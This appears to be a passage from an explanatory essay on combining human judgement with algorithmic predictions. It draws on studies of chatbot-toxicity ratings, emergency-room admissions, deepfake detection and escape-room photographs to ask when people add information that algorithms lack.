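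Guo and colleagues asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. All of them saw the verdict of one demographic group of raters, and the right answer was the majority verdict of raters from every group. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with no further help, 60.9% with the listed findings, and 48.2% with the direct prediction of a model trained for the task, although that prediction contained at least as much useful information as the findings. People may find reasons they can check easier to use than a prediction they have to take on trust.

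Two physicians who examined findings from heart cases thought that most of them made medical sense. But in one case, the model had missed the patient's history of heart problems. It can also miss rare findings, because the training method discards those that occur too rarely to measure reliably.

### Will the human contribution shrink?

More training can remove a person's advantage in ability, but not an advantage that comes from having information the algorithm lacks. In the example of hospital stays, the algorithm already made perfect use of the test results, so training it on results from a million more patients would not have improved it. Giving it a record of who had help at home would have made the doctor's estimate redundant.

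People may have less to add as records include more information. A hospital could include the use of blood thinners in its risk score. Newer models can read photographs, so the participants in the house-price experiment might not keep their advantage. ComplLLM also shows that software can help weigh a radiologist's observations once she has written them down.

Human involvement has also made results worse in some cases. In the deepfake experiment, much of the AI's information did not reach the final answer. Berger and colleagues' hybrid confirmation tree, which lets two people overrule an AI, was less accurate than the AI alone in their comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 review found a similar average shortfall for teams using generative AI.

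Such results show that people often use their knowledge badly or have too much power over the answer. They are weaker evidence that people have nothing to add, because many experiments give participants no information that the AI lacks. Involving people selectively can also help, as in Sun and colleagues' 2026 study of chest X-rays, although that result relied on pooled readings.

Some facts, however, are likely to remain unrecorded. A patient may mention a drug only when a doctor asks, and someone who has seldom seen a doctor may have almost no medical record. Alur and colleagues add that algorithms trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so a person's view may be most useful where the algorithms all agree. In another of their tests, people looked at photographs of groups and predicted whether each group had solved an escape-room puzzle. The best group of participants was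 67.3% accurate, and an algorithm using 33 features of each photograph was 72.2% accurate. People's answers still helped to predict success among cases that simple decision trees could not separate, though a model that used the whole photograph might find what those 33 features left out.

A later analysis of the emergency patients supports both sides. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. The doctors' decisions still carried information within groups. Yet using them in every group reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

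The researchers also considered rules that, for each group of patients, admitted everyone, discharged everyone, or left the decision to the doctor. One rule consulted doctors about only one group and automated 86% of decisions. It reduced the share of lower-risk patients admitted unnecessarily from 77.0% to 53.6%, but it admitted only 97.4% of high-risk patients, while doctors admitted 99.7%. Clinical guidelines call for at least 99%, so a hospital could not responsibly adopt the rule.

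Unrecorded knowledge alone also doesn't justify giving a person the final say. A doctor could note that a patient looks pale or takes blood thinners, and a formula could determine how much weight to give that information. She would still contribute as an observer, even if her overall judgement added nothing. This works less well for facts that nobody thought to include in the form, because someone has to notice them and recognise that they matter.

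The balance will change as records and algorithms change, and Hemmer and colleagues recommend monitoring it over time. The emergency departments could start recording blood thinner use, then repeat the pairing test with patients matched on that too. If swapping the doctors' decisions no longer added errors, blood thinner use would probably account for most of what the doctors had known.
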